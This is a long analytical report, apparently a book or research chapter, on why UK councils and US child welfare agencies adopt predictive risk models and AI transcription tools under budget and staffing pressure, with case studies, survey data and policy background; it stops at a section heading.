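# Why public social care agencies adopt AI under budget pressure, and how their reasons compare with frontline staff's views

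## What kinds of AI do social care agencies use, and who decides?

Public social care services protect children from harm and support adults who need help with daily life because of disability, illness or old age. Local councils run most of these services in the United Kingdom. In the United States, where services for children are called child welfare, states and counties run them. Over the past decade or so, these agencies have adopted artificial intelligence, first to estimate which children were most at risk and more recently to write up notes of visits and meetings. Their leaders say they have too little money and too few staff, and that they want decisions to depend less on who makes them. The social workers and caseworkers who use the software do not always agree with them. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of the work a tool is used for, so this section describes the work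 first.

### From first report to review

The Children Act 1989 gives English councils two main duties towards children. Section 17 requires them to provide services for any "child in need", a term that covers disabled children and children whose health or development will probably suffer without help. Section 47 requires them to make enquiries and decide whether to step in when they have reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The government's statutory guidance, *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026), sets out the practical steps.

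Anyone, such as a teacher, police officer or neighbour, can start a case by making a referral. A manager or practice supervisor (an experienced social worker who oversees the decisions of others) has one working day to decide what happens next. The child may need immediate protection, a section 17 assessment, or section 47 enquiries. If a referral falls below the legal threshold, the council may suggest other sources of help.

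A lead practitioner then assesses the family by visiting them at home, talking to the child, alone where possible, and gathering what schools, health services and other agencies know. The guidance groups this information under the child's development, the parents' or carers' capacity to meet the child's needs, and the influence of the wider family and surroundings. The practitioner should finish the assessment within 45 working days of the referral and must record the reason if it takes longer. A supervisor reviews the resulting judgement about need and harm.

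If the council stays involved, the lead practitioner draws up a plan with the family that lists the services, who will do what, and why. The practitioner and supervisor review the plan regularly. Neglect cases are hard to review because parents can make small improvements that do not last, and somebody has to judge whether the change is big and steady enough.

Each of these steps produces a document. The Local Government Association, in *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), asked English authorities how their social workers record information. Half let staff type it straight into the case system on location, 32% have staff record it first and re-enter it later, and 17% rely on handwritten or other manual notes that somebody types up afterwards.

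The American sequence is similar, except that most cases begin with a call to a hotline, where a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. A caseworker then visits the family, and the agency may offer services, close the case or ask a court to remove the child. In England, the Care Act 2014 governs social care for adults. A council must assess anyone who appears to need care and support, regardless of their finances. It must then check the findings against national eligibility criteria, write a plan with the person and keep it under review.

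### Why frontline staff make policy

English councils employ more than 56,000 social workers for children and adults, according to the trade site LocalGov (Eichler, 2026). Practice supervisors rank above them, followed by practice leaders, who are often assistant directors and are responsible for social work across the whole authority.

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that much policy takes shape at the bottom of this hierarchy, even though it formally comes from the top. His street-level bureaucrats are people who deal with the public face to face, including social workers, police officers and teachers. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), summarising his idea, explains that these workers make decisions about clients by interpreting policy for the situation in front of them. They never have enough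 time for everyone with a claim on it, so they ration it by choosing whom to visit first, how long to stay, which worries to follow up and how much to write down. If a council promises to help families early but its social workers have time only for emergencies, families get an emergency service.

Rationing depends on discretion, the room a worker has to judge an individual case within the rules. Child protection law also requires discretion, because people draw the line around "significant harm" in different places. According to the English guidance, "understanding harm involves judgement and balance." Social workers are also short of time. In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI, estimates that they spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they serve.

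Software can widen or narrow frontline workers' discretion, depending largely on what it does. Saxena and Guha, who spent two years observing a US child welfare agency, draw on earlier work by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein to explain why an algorithm is a poor substitute for a frontline worker. A worker who meets an unfamiliar case can rethink the rule on the spot, while an algorithm applies the pattern it already has, and a developer can correct it only afterwards, with new data. Saxena and Guha also cite research in which public service workers welcomed digital systems that supported the professional side of their job.

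### Three generations of tools

Structured assessment tools came first, and the early ones were on paper. A worker answers a fixed questionnaire, each answer carries points, and the total usually falls into a band such as low, moderate or high, with a suggested response attached. A question might ask how many earlier reports the agency holds on the family, with no points for none, one point for one or two, and two points for more. The designers may set the points by expert agreement or derive them from statistics on past cases. These tools can guide how fast to respond, whether to open a case, or what level of service to offer. One example, the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), is widely used in the United States. Few people would now call a scored form AI, but it meets Saxena and Guha's definition of an algorithm, a computational system that takes in data, processes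 it and produces an output. It also got agencies used to putting a number beside a professional's opinion.

With a structured tool, the worker supplies every answer. Predictive risk models, which came next, instead use records that the agency and other public bodies already hold. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Governing AI Systems*, define them as statistical models that estimate the chance of some future bad event and rank cases by it. A developer collects past cases whose outcome is known, picks the outcome to predict (removal from home within two years, say), and has the computer work out how much weight each item in the records should carry. For a new case, the model combines the weighted items into a probability, which the screen may show as a score or a band.

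In child welfare, these models most often inform the first decision in a case. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which gives hotline screeners a risk score based on more than 100 variables, including jail and welfare records. Councils can apply the same technique to adults. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), a survey of councils' AI use, lists assigning someone to an adult social care pathway as an example of predictive AI.

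It is easy to overlook that someone must choose which outcome a predictive model predicts and how high a score must be to trigger action. Yoo and colleagues point out that on a typical technology team the data scientist makes both choices. In Lipsky's terms, the data scientist is making policy too, though away from the front line.

The third generation uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its main product in social care is the AI transcription tool, which records a conversation, turns the speech into text and drafts a document from it. The best-known British example is Magic Notes, from Beam, which also runs welfare services for councils. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2025) describes it as a web application that works on any device with a microphone, online or offline. After the conversation, the software writes a summary in the authority's own reporting template.

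AI note-taking appeals in adult social care because social workers often take few notes during a visit, to keep the conversation personal, and then need longer to write the report. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, a case study of one London borough, describes staff using Beam's software to transcribe and summarise care visits for case notes and assessments.

Transcription tools can affect decisions about people, even though formally they only produce drafts. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must check an AI output before anyone uses it. But a supervisor reviewing an assessment relies on the written account, and may never learn what the summary left out. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, notes that many of these products now summarise, write reports or offer decision support, where errors are harder to spot than in a plain transcript.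 *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes meetings that the non-profit Social Finance ran for England's Department for Education, where by late 2026 social workers and managers were also discussing AI agents built for particular tasks.

### Who takes part in adopting a tool

No national body in the UK requires social workers to use AI. Wassall and colleagues note that each local authority decides whether to use predictive tools, and the same has been true of transcription tools. Agency leaders formally make the decision within each authority. Newcastle City Council's public record for Magic Notes names an assistant director in adult social care as the responsible owner, and shows a proof-of-concept pilot followed by a negotiated 12-month contract. Suffolk County Council piloted two rival products, Magic Notes and System C's Formflow, before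 choosing. The people handling the purchase may know little about social work. A general corporate procurement officer buys technology for children's services in 48% of the authorities that the Local Government Association surveyed for its 2026 report, and a children's services specialist does so in only 8%.

In-house developers could in principle build what an agency needs, but few authorities have the staff. The median English authority has about six and a half full-time technology posts supporting children's services, and only 42% of authorities report that their data staff use programming languages such as Python or R. Some authorities share the development work. Barnsley Council uses Sonic Brief, a recording tool that people in local government developed with Microsoft, and central government's AI team, i.AI, offers a tool called Minute.

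Most agencies therefore depend on suppliers, whose influence continues after the sale. Yoo and colleagues describe how a commercial product team weighs requests from all its customers, so a change that matters greatly to one agency may never be prioritised. The software also keeps changing after the contract is signed. Existing suppliers have a further advantage because they can add AI features to products that staff already use every day. Two companies, System C and the Access Group, provide the children's case management system in 104 of the 110 authorities that answered the Local Government Association. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, a University of Birmingham review, warns that such additions could force AI on councils that never set out to buy it.

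Frontline staff tend to be involved late. Yoo and colleagues argue that social workers are rarely present for any of the decisions that fix how a system behaves: the problem it addresses, its data, its output, the threshold that triggers action, and who reviews it before release. Once a transcription tool arrives, however, staff have had a great deal of say over how they use it. Parker's 2026 article reports that some social workers leave it off with certain families, some dictate into it between appointments, and others run it in internal meetings. This is consistent with Lipsky's account of frontline discretion. Frontline managers stand between those who design the systems and the staff who use them, because they supervise the work and approve assessments that software may have partly drafted.

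The British government mostly encourages and advises agencies. According to Fenning, its AI Opportunities Action Plan urges the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI products. The Department for Education has helped publish guidance on data analytics tools in children's social care, including an ethics self-assessment, according to its *Government response to the national workload action group report*. But when the department opened a call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), it admitted having "limited information" on what councils were doing. The US government relies more on funding. Saxena and Guha describe federal money for agencies that install a newer kind of child welfare data system, which links records from courts, schools and the Medicaid health programme.

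### How widely agencies use them

Predictive tools spread early and unevenly. Wassall and colleagues cite a count of 53 of England's 152 local authorities using them in 2018, though this includes many kinds of predictive tools, not just risk scores for children. In the United States, a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. Both figures are now out of date, and by mid-2022 several places, including Illinois, Los Angeles County and Oregon, had already dropped their models.

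Transcription tools spread quickly. Magic Notes launched in 2023, and Parker reports that 85 UK local authorities were using a single AI transcription tool by 2025. Later supplier figures are higher but need some care. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2026) mentions work with over 100 local authorities, but this describes the whole company, which also sells other services. Social Enterprise UK, a membership body for businesses with a social purpose, says 65,000 practitioners in more than 200 organisations use Magic Notes, but that total includes health, employment services and central government.

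The Local Government Association published the best recent count for England in July 2026, based on a survey from November and December 2025. Of 151 authorities, 110 replied, and 79% of those were using AI in children's services. Of the authorities using AI, 95% had Microsoft Copilot (a general office assistant), 53% had Magic Notes, 10% had Minute and 8% had a product of their own.

The headline figure probably overstates the sector's use of AI a little, because Copilot comes with Microsoft's standard office software and an authority could count as a user if only a few staff had tried it. The authorities that did not reply were also about twice as likely as those that did to be rated "requires improvement" by the inspectorate. The figure for Magic Notes is more informative because councils have to buy it separately, and 46 of the 110 had done so. Only 4% had an AI strategy specific to children's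 services, although 74% had given staff some guidance on using AI.

The number of authorities with AI tools is a poor guide to how many workers use them. In 2025 the magazine Community Care polled 861 practitioners, and 30% said they used AI in their daily work, up from 21% of 713 in a similar poll a year earlier. Parker's estimate that about a third of social workers use generative AI rests on this poll, reported in *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*, so it is not separate confirmation. Respondents chose whether to take part, so they may not be representative, but the rise fits the council figures. Most authorities had some form of AI, but many individual workers did not use it, which helps explain why techUK, the technology industry's trade body, still described AI in children's social care in 2026 as early and exploratory.

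The 2026 survey does not update the 2018 figure because its list of AI tools does not name predictive risk models. Interest in these models continues in the United States, where the federal Administration for Children and Families has committed $6 million to states that want to expand pilots of predictive analytics in child welfare.

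## Do tight budgets and staff shortages lead agencies to adopt AI?

Leaders of social care agencies usually say they buy AI tools because they are short of money and staff, and those pressures are real. The shortages explain fairly well why agencies are willing to buy, but they are much less useful for explaining which agencies buy, or when, because nearly all are short of money and some bought years before others. Supplier demonstrations, government grants and the example of neighbouring councils seem to account for part of the difference.

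### From legal duty to software purchase

The law largely fixes the demand for social care. A council can cancel a festival to save money, but it must still meet its duties under the Children Act and the Care Act, so managers can only make people wait or give each case less time. English councils must also set a balanced budget every year, and their spending limit may not rise with their workload.

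The Association of Directors of Adult Social Services (ADASS, 2026) surveyed the directors of all 153 English councils with social care duties, and 136 replied. Scaling up their answers, it estimates that councils overspent their adult social care budgets by £715 million in 2025/26, the second consecutive overspend of around three-quarters of a billion. Directors planned to save £909 million in 2026/27. For that year the government gave 32 of these councils Exceptional Financial Support, which lets a council pay for day-to-day services with borrowed money or money from selling assets. Half of the councils thought they would probably need to apply for it within three years. The association wants more money for social care, so its members' opinions need some caution, but overspends are recorded in councils' accounts.

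Budget pressure also shows in waiting lists. More than 400,000 people in England were waiting for an assessment, for care or a direct payment to start, or for a review of their care plan. Nearly 97,000 were waiting for an assessment under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the legal checks on care that confines a person who cannot consent to it, and 47% of them had waited six months or more. Only 46% of directors were fully confident of meeting their legal duties on safeguarding.

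Councils are also short of staff. The Department for Education's *Children's social work workforce* reports about 6,000 full-time-equivalent vacancies for children's social workers in England on 30 September 2025, or 14% of posts. In the year before, 11.8% of children's social workers left their authority. Agency workers covered about three-quarters of the vacancies, and the government has been trying to reduce councils' reliance on them, partly because of the cost.

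The best evidence from Scotland is a director's account of his own service. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work for Dumfries and Galloway Council, spoke at a webinar in early 2026. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, published the transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Morgan cited two national reports, *Setting the Bar* and *Taking the Wheel*, as finding that many social work graduates never enter the profession and many others leave it, with administration among the main reasons. His own council was struggling to recruit and keep social workers.

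In the United States, Saxena and Guha describe child welfare agencies with severely limited resources, heavy workloads and high staff turnover. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, reports that state and local governments as a whole had twice as many job openings as hires in November 2023, and that one in four public sector jobs in Hawaii was empty. Idaho's head of human resources was looking for ways to provide services with fewer people and expected technology to take on many of the unfilled jobs. These figures are three years old and cover far more than child welfare, so they show a general staff shortage but little about caseworkers in particular.

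Paperwork also takes a large share of social workers' time. Imogen Parker estimates that British social workers spend about a fifth of their week face to face with people. *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), a press release from the Department of Health and Social Care, reports that before adult social workers in the borough of Swindon tried an AI tool, an assessment took them an hour and a half of conversation and four hours of writing up. A council with a queue of people waiting for assessments can easily conclude that it should cut the writing time first.

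A manager who is short of staff can ask for more or look for something that saves the existing staff time. Trying software can cost much less than hiring. CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, a case study from the professional body for public finance accountants, reports that a 12-week trial of Magic Notes with 20 volunteers cost £25,000. That is about half the median base salary of a full-time children's social worker in England (£47,200), before pension and other employment costs. A council must also fund a new post every year, and may still fail to fill it. However, the price of a trial excludes other costs of using the software, including the full contract and the time staff spend on training and checking drafts.

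Advocates of predictive risk models make a similar case in the United States. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), describes the models as "far less resource-intensive" than the questionnaires that caseworkers complete by hand. The Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP, 2026), a think tank, assures agencies that most models run on data they already collect and don't require a major technology overhaul.

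The last step in this reasoning is the weakest. Saving an hour of a social worker's time does not by itself reduce council spending. The saving is cashable, meaning that it lowers spending, only if the council then removes a post, uses fewer agency workers or leaves a vacancy unfilled. Otherwise the council has paid for software and gained staff time, which may be well worth having but does not help close a budget gap. A Scottish council and an English one have made opposite choices about what to do with the time saved.

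### Dumfries and Galloway buys a typist

Morgan began by finding out how his children and families staff spent their week. On average they worked nine hours more than they were paid for. They spent more than a day travelling, since the council covers about 6,500 square kilometres, and a third of their time on administration. Social workers had to do some of that administration themselves, but others could have done the rest.

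His first idea was to hire more administrative workers, but there was no budget for them. He could have paid for them by cutting frontline posts, but that "just didn't sit right with me", he said. He also feared that more staff would leave during the restructuring this would require.

Roughly two years before the webinar, Morgan saw a demonstration of Magic Notes and arranged the same one for his heads of IT and procurement. The head of IT was less enthusiastic because he was used to more established products such as Microsoft Copilot, but he wanted the council to try something. Morgan started with the adult support and protection team, partly because its work is complex and required by law, and partly because it had many vacancies and he wanted a quick effect. Staff reported saving up to nine hours a week, and Morgan extended the tool to the whole of social work.

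Morgan told his audience he had been clear from the first day that this was "not a cost saving exercise". He knew that some other areas had treated the freed time as a chance to give social workers more cases, but he thought his own staff were already too busy.

Morgan's statement is compatible with the view that budget pressure led to the purchase. The council bought the software because it could not afford the people he had wanted first, not to reduce its spending. He described the tool as a Dictaphone and a typist in one, and recalled that earlier in his career he could hand a recording to the administrative team to type up. Later he did the typing himself. The software took over typing that had passed from support staff to social workers.

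The lack of money alone would not have produced this result, though. Without the demonstration, the missing budget for administrative staff might have led to a reorganisation or to no change.

### Worcestershire proposes to cut posts

Worcestershire County Council in the English Midlands was in much deeper financial trouble. Its leader, Matt Jenkins, put its funding gap at £98 million (Eichler, 2026, *Worcestershire council faces £98m funding gap*). The previous administration had already raised council tax by 9% and obtained about £60 million in emergency government support. Jenkins said his coalition would rely on cost-saving measures, including AI, but warned that cuts alone could not close the gap. He also pointed to sharply rising demand for children's and adult social care.

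Two months later, the council was consulting on removing 22 full-time-equivalent posts in children's and adult social care. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026), citing a BBC story, reports that AI would take over the administrative work. Social workers would record their meetings with Beam Notes, which drafts the reports and could free 20% to 30% of their time. The council planned to cut the equivalent of 100 jobs across all its services.

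Adam Kent, the deputy leader, argued that AI was "a way of transforming services", not of removing staff, and that it would improve productivity and accuracy. Unison, a trade union that represents council workers, said it was "deeply concerned" about automation replacing people and called the posts "critical to safeguarding".

Kent's argument is hard to reconcile with a consultation on removing 22 posts, unless he meant that the budget would have forced the cuts anyway and the software would soften their effects. That reading is plausible, and if it is right, the funding gap caused the job cuts and the software made them easier to defend.

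Whether the union's objection holds depends on what the 22 people do. A transcription tool can draft the record of a meeting, but it cannot chase a school that has not replied or calm a parent who rings while the social worker is out on a visit. The council has a reasonable case if the posts are mainly typing, but if they include a lot of this other work, somebody else will have to do it, probably the social workers.

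If the tool saves each social worker 20% to 30% of a week, as the council estimates, between 73 and 110 social workers would have to use it successfully to free as many hours as 22 full-time posts provide. Hours spent covering for the lost posts would then not be available for families.

The savings are small compared with the £98 million gap. Assuming, for illustration, that each post costs £50,000 a year, removing 22 posts would save £1.1 million, or just over 1% of the gap. All 100 planned job cuts would save about 5%.

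Worcestershire's interest in AI also predates the proposal. By March, Worcestershire County Council (2026) had an AI strategy for 2025 to 2028, with a foreword by its head of IT and digital. The council was already in financial difficulty by then, so money may still have influenced the strategy. But the strategy suggests that the £98 million gap changed what the council wanted from AI more than it created the interest. The proposal for the 22 posts was still under consultation in November 2026.

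### Does pressure explain who adopts?

Some councils buy AI without being in severe financial distress. The Local Government Association's survey in late 2025 found that 46 of the 110 English children's services departments that replied had the AI tool Magic Notes. Only 32 councils in the country received emergency support for the following year. Even if all 32 had bought the tool, at least 14 of the buyers would have been councils that did not receive that support. These counts do not show how many of the 32 bought it, so distress may still make a purchase more likely.

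Almost every English director of adult social care has savings to find and people waiting. This milder pressure may be necessary for a council to buy AI, but it cannot by itself explain why one council bought in 2024 and its neighbour did not.

Staff shortages also do not easily explain the timing of adoption. According to Department for Education figures, shortages of children's social workers eased over the same years in which transcription tools spread.

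| Children's social workers in England | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy rate | 20% | 14% |
| Turnover during the year | 17.2% | 11.8% |
| Agency workers (full-time equivalent) | 6,760 | 5,416 |
| Average caseload | 16.6 | 15.2 |
| Sickness absence | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Magic Notes launched in 2023, after vacancies had peaked, and the big wave of purchases came as turnover fell to its lowest level since the series began in 2017. The software is unlikely to have caused much of the improvement. Vacancies began to fall before many councils had the tool, and the department thinks new rules on agency staff helped reduce the number of agency workers.

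Workload may still be a motive. The caseload figure does not reflect how complicated the cases are, and sickness absence has not improved. A director may also buy AI in 2025 because of staffing problems in 2022. But the claim that councils turned to AI because staff shortages were getting worse does not fit the English figures for children's services.

American experience with predictive risk models suggests instead that adoption takes resources that struggling agencies lack. Few agencies in the United States use the models, even though overloaded caseworkers are common. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) met with 21 state and local agencies in December 2025 to discuss the models, and only four came from places where counties used them. Many agencies worried that their data was not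 clean enough. The article also cites a National Association of Counties report in which counties across the country describe ageing systems that slow caseworkers down.

Erin Dalton directs human services in Allegheny County, which has used a risk model since 2016. She said the county has "some of the best integrated data in the country" and that this helps its workers make better safety decisions. In her experience, agencies' ability to share data matters more than flaws in the data. An agency with old, separate databases may need help more than Allegheny did but be less able to adopt a model. FREOPP's assurance that agencies can build a model "in any environment" is hard to reconcile with the reluctance agencies describe.

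Spare resources matter less for transcription tools than for predictive models, because transcription tools are much easier to install. A council needs a device with a microphone, some training and a data protection check, but it does not have to repair twenty years of records first. This is probably why transcription tools spread quickly among English councils with tight budgets, while only a few well-equipped agencies used predictive models.

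### Suppliers and neighbouring councils

Kingston, the London borough that uses Magic Notes in adult social care, bought the product after its seller, Beam, approached the council. In Think Digital Partners' *Harnessing AI to empower frontline social workers* (2024), Sue Taylor, a senior digital product manager at the council, says that time and money were short and adds, "We didn't really go actively looking for the solution." She recognised the problem that Beam's product addressed. She had accompanied a social worker on a visit to a care home, and when she returned two weeks later to finish the session, the care plan and case notes were still unwritten.

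Directors of adult social care in the West Midlands have a digital network, which Solihull's assistant director for service delivery chaired. The network invited Beam to demonstrate its product live, and the demonstration persuaded Solihull's staff to start a trial. Social workers and the operations manager for adult social care in Kingston also attended a live demonstration, according to the Local Government Association.

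Demonstrations are a persuasive way to sell this kind of software because people watch it produce in minutes a document that they know takes hours, and they can judge the result against their own experience. But a demonstration doesn't show how often drafts go wrong over hundreds of real visits. In Kingston, the supplier, Beam, was also involved in gathering the evidence. It and the council set up the process through which staff record how much time they save and what they do with it, and both use the results to adjust the templates.

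Beam first built Magic Notes for its own caseworkers, who were struggling with administration, according to Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam's AI tool in social care*. A shortage of time therefore helped create the product, but the shortage was at Beam, the supplier, rather than at a public agency.

AI transcription tools have spread quickly, which fits imitation between councils. Community Care's *AI could be time-saving for social workers but needs regulation* reported that 28 English councils were using or testing Magic Notes at about the time of the magazine's first poll of practitioners in 2024. Parker's UK-wide count for a single transcription tool in 2025 was 85. The two counts cover different areas and degrees of use, so they give only a rough measure of growth. A useful new product with an energetic sales team would also be expected to spread quickly, and the totals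 don't show whether directors bought it because a neighbouring council had or because Beam contacted them.

American suppliers and advisers appeal more openly to the direction of government policy. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) says that "federal momentum is accelerating this shift" towards wider use of data. Mathematica is a research and consulting firm that works for public agencies, so it stands to gain work from the shift, but the federal encouragement it describes does exist.

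### Ministers, federal grants and the executive order

When Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, he said AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork". Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports the remark and a Downing Street meeting between Starmer, Beam's chief executive and staff from Ealing Council, where more than 100 social workers used Magic Notes. The meeting gave Beam publicity that few small suppliers to local government get.

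On 20 November 2026 the government published its first guidance on AI covering both children's and adult social care in England. The guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and gives practical advice to help councils and care providers make informed decisions. The announcement does not mention any obligation to adopt AI or any money to pay for it. Ministers argued for AI as a way to save time. Alison McGovern, the care minister, said that endless paperwork takes the focus away from the people who need care, and Josh MacAlister, the children's minister, said AI could free social workers to use their skills where they matter most.

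The examples in the announcement were old or small. The Department of Health and Social Care cited a 63% reduction in "administrative time" at Swindon, from a trial that the borough had finished two years earlier. In Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), the figure covers only the time social workers spend compiling assessments and logging case notes. The other example was Hey Geraldine, an assistant that Peterborough's council built on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It had answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours in total.

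The guidance cannot explain most existing purchases, since most English authorities were already using AI in children's services a year before it appeared. It may matter more for the councils that held back, because nervous directors can now point to national principles. LocalGov had published its report on Worcestershire's 22 posts three days before the announcement. Ministers were promising that saved time would go to families, while Worcestershire was proposing to use it to manage with fewer staff, and nothing in the announcement would prevent that.

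The latest US federal push for AI in child welfare comes from an executive order, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*, which President Trump signed on 13 November 2025. It requires the health secretary to take action within 180 days to expand states' use of "predictive analytics and tools powered by artificial intelligence" to recruit and keep foster carers, match children with carers, and direct federal child welfare money to where it has most effect. The order does not mention scoring families for risk or using AI to decide which reports to investigate, although many summaries treat it as an instruction to use predictive models in child protection.

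The order could also encourage such tools indirectly, because it requires an annual scorecard of how well states reduce unnecessary entries into foster care and shorten the time between a report and an investigation. A state that scores badly may look for a tool that is supposed to help. Like the agencies, the order describes many caseworkers as overburdened and information systems as often outdated. The American advocacy group Children's Rights objected in *The Administration's new child welfare Executive Order raises critical question* that the order gave little detail on how its reforms would be paid for.

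Administration officials then went further than the order's text. ACF's March 2026 issue brief lists hotline screening first among uses for predictive models. In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots and described the order as a direction to expand predictive analytics "to improve outcomes for children and families". That wording includes risk scores, which the order's three purposes do not clearly cover.

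In August, the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) awarded ten jurisdictions about $600,000 each for three-year pilots of predictive analytics in child welfare, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. The recipients were eight states, including Texas, Ohio and New Jersey, plus the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. Some plan to use a model to sort hotline calls, while others want help with foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork. Alex Adams, who runs ACF, also urged states not to wait for another round of grants, because a standing federal programme already matches 50% of certain costs.

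Earmarked money can lead an agency to adopt AI even when software is not what it needs most. A director with a $600,000 grant for predictive analytics cannot spend it on six more caseworkers. At $200,000 a year, the grant is small for a state agency, but it pays for a project that would otherwise have to compete with foster care payments and salaries. Saxena and Guha make a similar point about American child welfare agencies, which depend partly on federal and philanthropic money and can win more of it if they invest in innovative programmes and link their systems.

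Private donors also fund AI in related services. Yoo and colleagues report that the Ballmer Group, the Gates Foundation and their partners committed $8.5 million in 2025 to AI tools that help people claim food assistance, housing and other benefits. With both kinds of funding, a tight budget makes an agency more willing to accept outside money, and the funder decides how it is spent.

Grants cannot fully explain adoption in the United States either. Allegheny County started using its model nine years before the executive order, and agencies had to want a pilot enough to apply for a grant. Nebraska's child welfare department, one of the ten winners, listed better decisions and earlier permanent homes for children among its reasons for the pilot in Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*.

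Some agencies adopt AI after a scandal. *Challenges facing agencies*, by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, is an older summary of interviews with agencies, researchers and vendors. It mentions two starting points for predictive analytics, "an unfortunate event" and a directive to improve performance on some measure. Saxena and Guha explain that such events are so powerful in child welfare because the press and public criticise agencies both for the harm they do when they remove children from their parents and for failing to remove a child who then dies. A director facing both criticisms has a reason to want a tool that helps with high-stakes decisions even if the budget is healthy.

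### Staff who start before their managers

A shortage of time could also lead to adoption through frontline staff, if workers start using a chatbot on their own to get through their notes and managers then buy an official tool to bring the practice under control.

The Roosevelt Institute's report gives some support to the idea that, across American government, a good deal of everyday AI use never went through a formal decision. In an October 2023 survey, mayors' answers suggested that only 2% of cities were using AI. Less than a year later, more than half of the senior federal, state and local government workers in another survey said they regularly used AI applications. The surveys asked different people about different things, so the gap between them does not measure unofficial use, but it is large enough to suggest that such use was common.

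Evidence from social care is thinner and points mostly the other way. In Community Care's first poll, 21% of respondents used AI for daily social work, but the question named Copilot and Magic Notes, which employers often supply, so the figure may include use that employers initiated. In Dumfries and Galloway and in Kingston, managers were ahead of their staff. Morgan made training compulsory in Dumfries and Galloway but left use of the tool voluntary, and about 300 of the 1,100 trained staff used it regularly. Kingston uses weekly reports on staff feedback to spot where more training might improve take-up.

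### What interviews and surveys can show about cause

Most of the evidence on motives comes from managers describing their own decisions. These accounts help establish the order of events and the options people considered. Morgan, for example, says he wanted administrative staff, found no budget and then saw a demonstration. Council papers could confirm or contradict each step. He also implies that he would have hired staff if he had had more money, and a claim that tight budgets caused the adoption needs this kind of comparison.

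But he was speaking at a public event about two years after the decision, about a project he had started and thought a success. People in that position tend to say they had a problem and then looked for a solution, even when the solution came first. Taylor's remark about Kingston deserves more weight on this point because it contradicts that usual account, and a council officer gains nothing by admitting that the seller approached the council first.

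Officials in the same government can also give different reasons. Idaho's head of human resources spoke of providing services with fewer people. Lance McCleve, who was preparing to launch a predictive model in the state's child welfare service, told StateScoop that the model would help workers pause and look at a case as a whole. Both may have been sincere, since one was responsible for staffing and the other for child protection.

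A more basic problem is that researchers mostly interview adopters. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 39 interviews, for example, were mainly with social workers who had used transcription tools. Studies largely leave out directors who had the same vacancies and overspend, and perhaps saw the same demonstration, but bought nothing. Without them, interviews can show that budget pressure was a factor in a decision, but not that it explains why some agencies adopted AI and others did not.

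Surveys of many organisations could help show whether tight budgets lead agencies to adopt AI, but the available ones ask a slightly different question. *Exploring artificial intelligence adoption in public organizations*, by Neumann, Guirguis and Steiner, reviews a study by Mikalef and others of municipalities in Germany, Norway and Finland. The factors most closely tied to a municipality's ability to use AI were its perceived financial cost, the organisation's openness to innovation, government pressure, government incentives and supportive regulation. Public pressure and how valuable managers thought AI would be mattered less. The result supports the view that grants and pressure from ministers matter a lot. However, the study measured the perceived cost of AI, which a municipality can find high whether or not it has a deficit.

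Neumann and colleagues compared eight Swiss public organisations at three stages, from assessing AI to managing it. The importance of technological and organisational factors varied by stage, and outside influences generally mattered less. This differs from the finding for the German, Norwegian and Finnish municipalities, perhaps because Swiss organisations face less central pressure, or because eight cases are too few to show its effect. Neither study covers social care, and neither tests whether organisations with larger budget shortfalls are more likely to adopt AI.

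A funding reform in England would allow a better test. Under the Fair Funding Review 2.0, the government began changing how it divides central funding between councils in 2026–27, and it is phasing in the change over three years. Some councils will lose funding relative to others because of a national formula, not because of anything their directors did. If budget pressure drives adoption, these councils should buy more AI tools than similar councils whose funding rose. They might also be more likely to cut posts when they do, as Worcestershire did.

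The American grants offer a similar comparison. ACF received 21 applications from 20 jurisdictions and chose ten, leaving ten jurisdictions that wanted a pilot but did not get the money. If most of those ten have built a model anyway by 2029, the grants will have mattered less than the agencies' own wish for one.

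## Why do agencies call these tools objective and evidence-based?

Some agencies wanted a predictive risk model before anyone offered them a grant to build one, and they usually say they want it to improve decisions. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County's web page about its hotline risk score, gives the score's purpose as "the singular goal of improving child safety". Such statements rest on the argument that human decisions vary too much and that a statistical score is objective.

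Agencies have good evidence that unaided decisions vary a lot, and that statistical rules usually predict at least as well as people do. But calling a tool "objective" or "evidence-based" also helps protect an agency from blame, and a tool can be called evidence-based without anyone having shown that it helps children. Both terms are applied mainly to structured assessment tools and predictive risk models, since AI transcription tools are promoted mainly as a way to save time.

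### The case for a statistical rule

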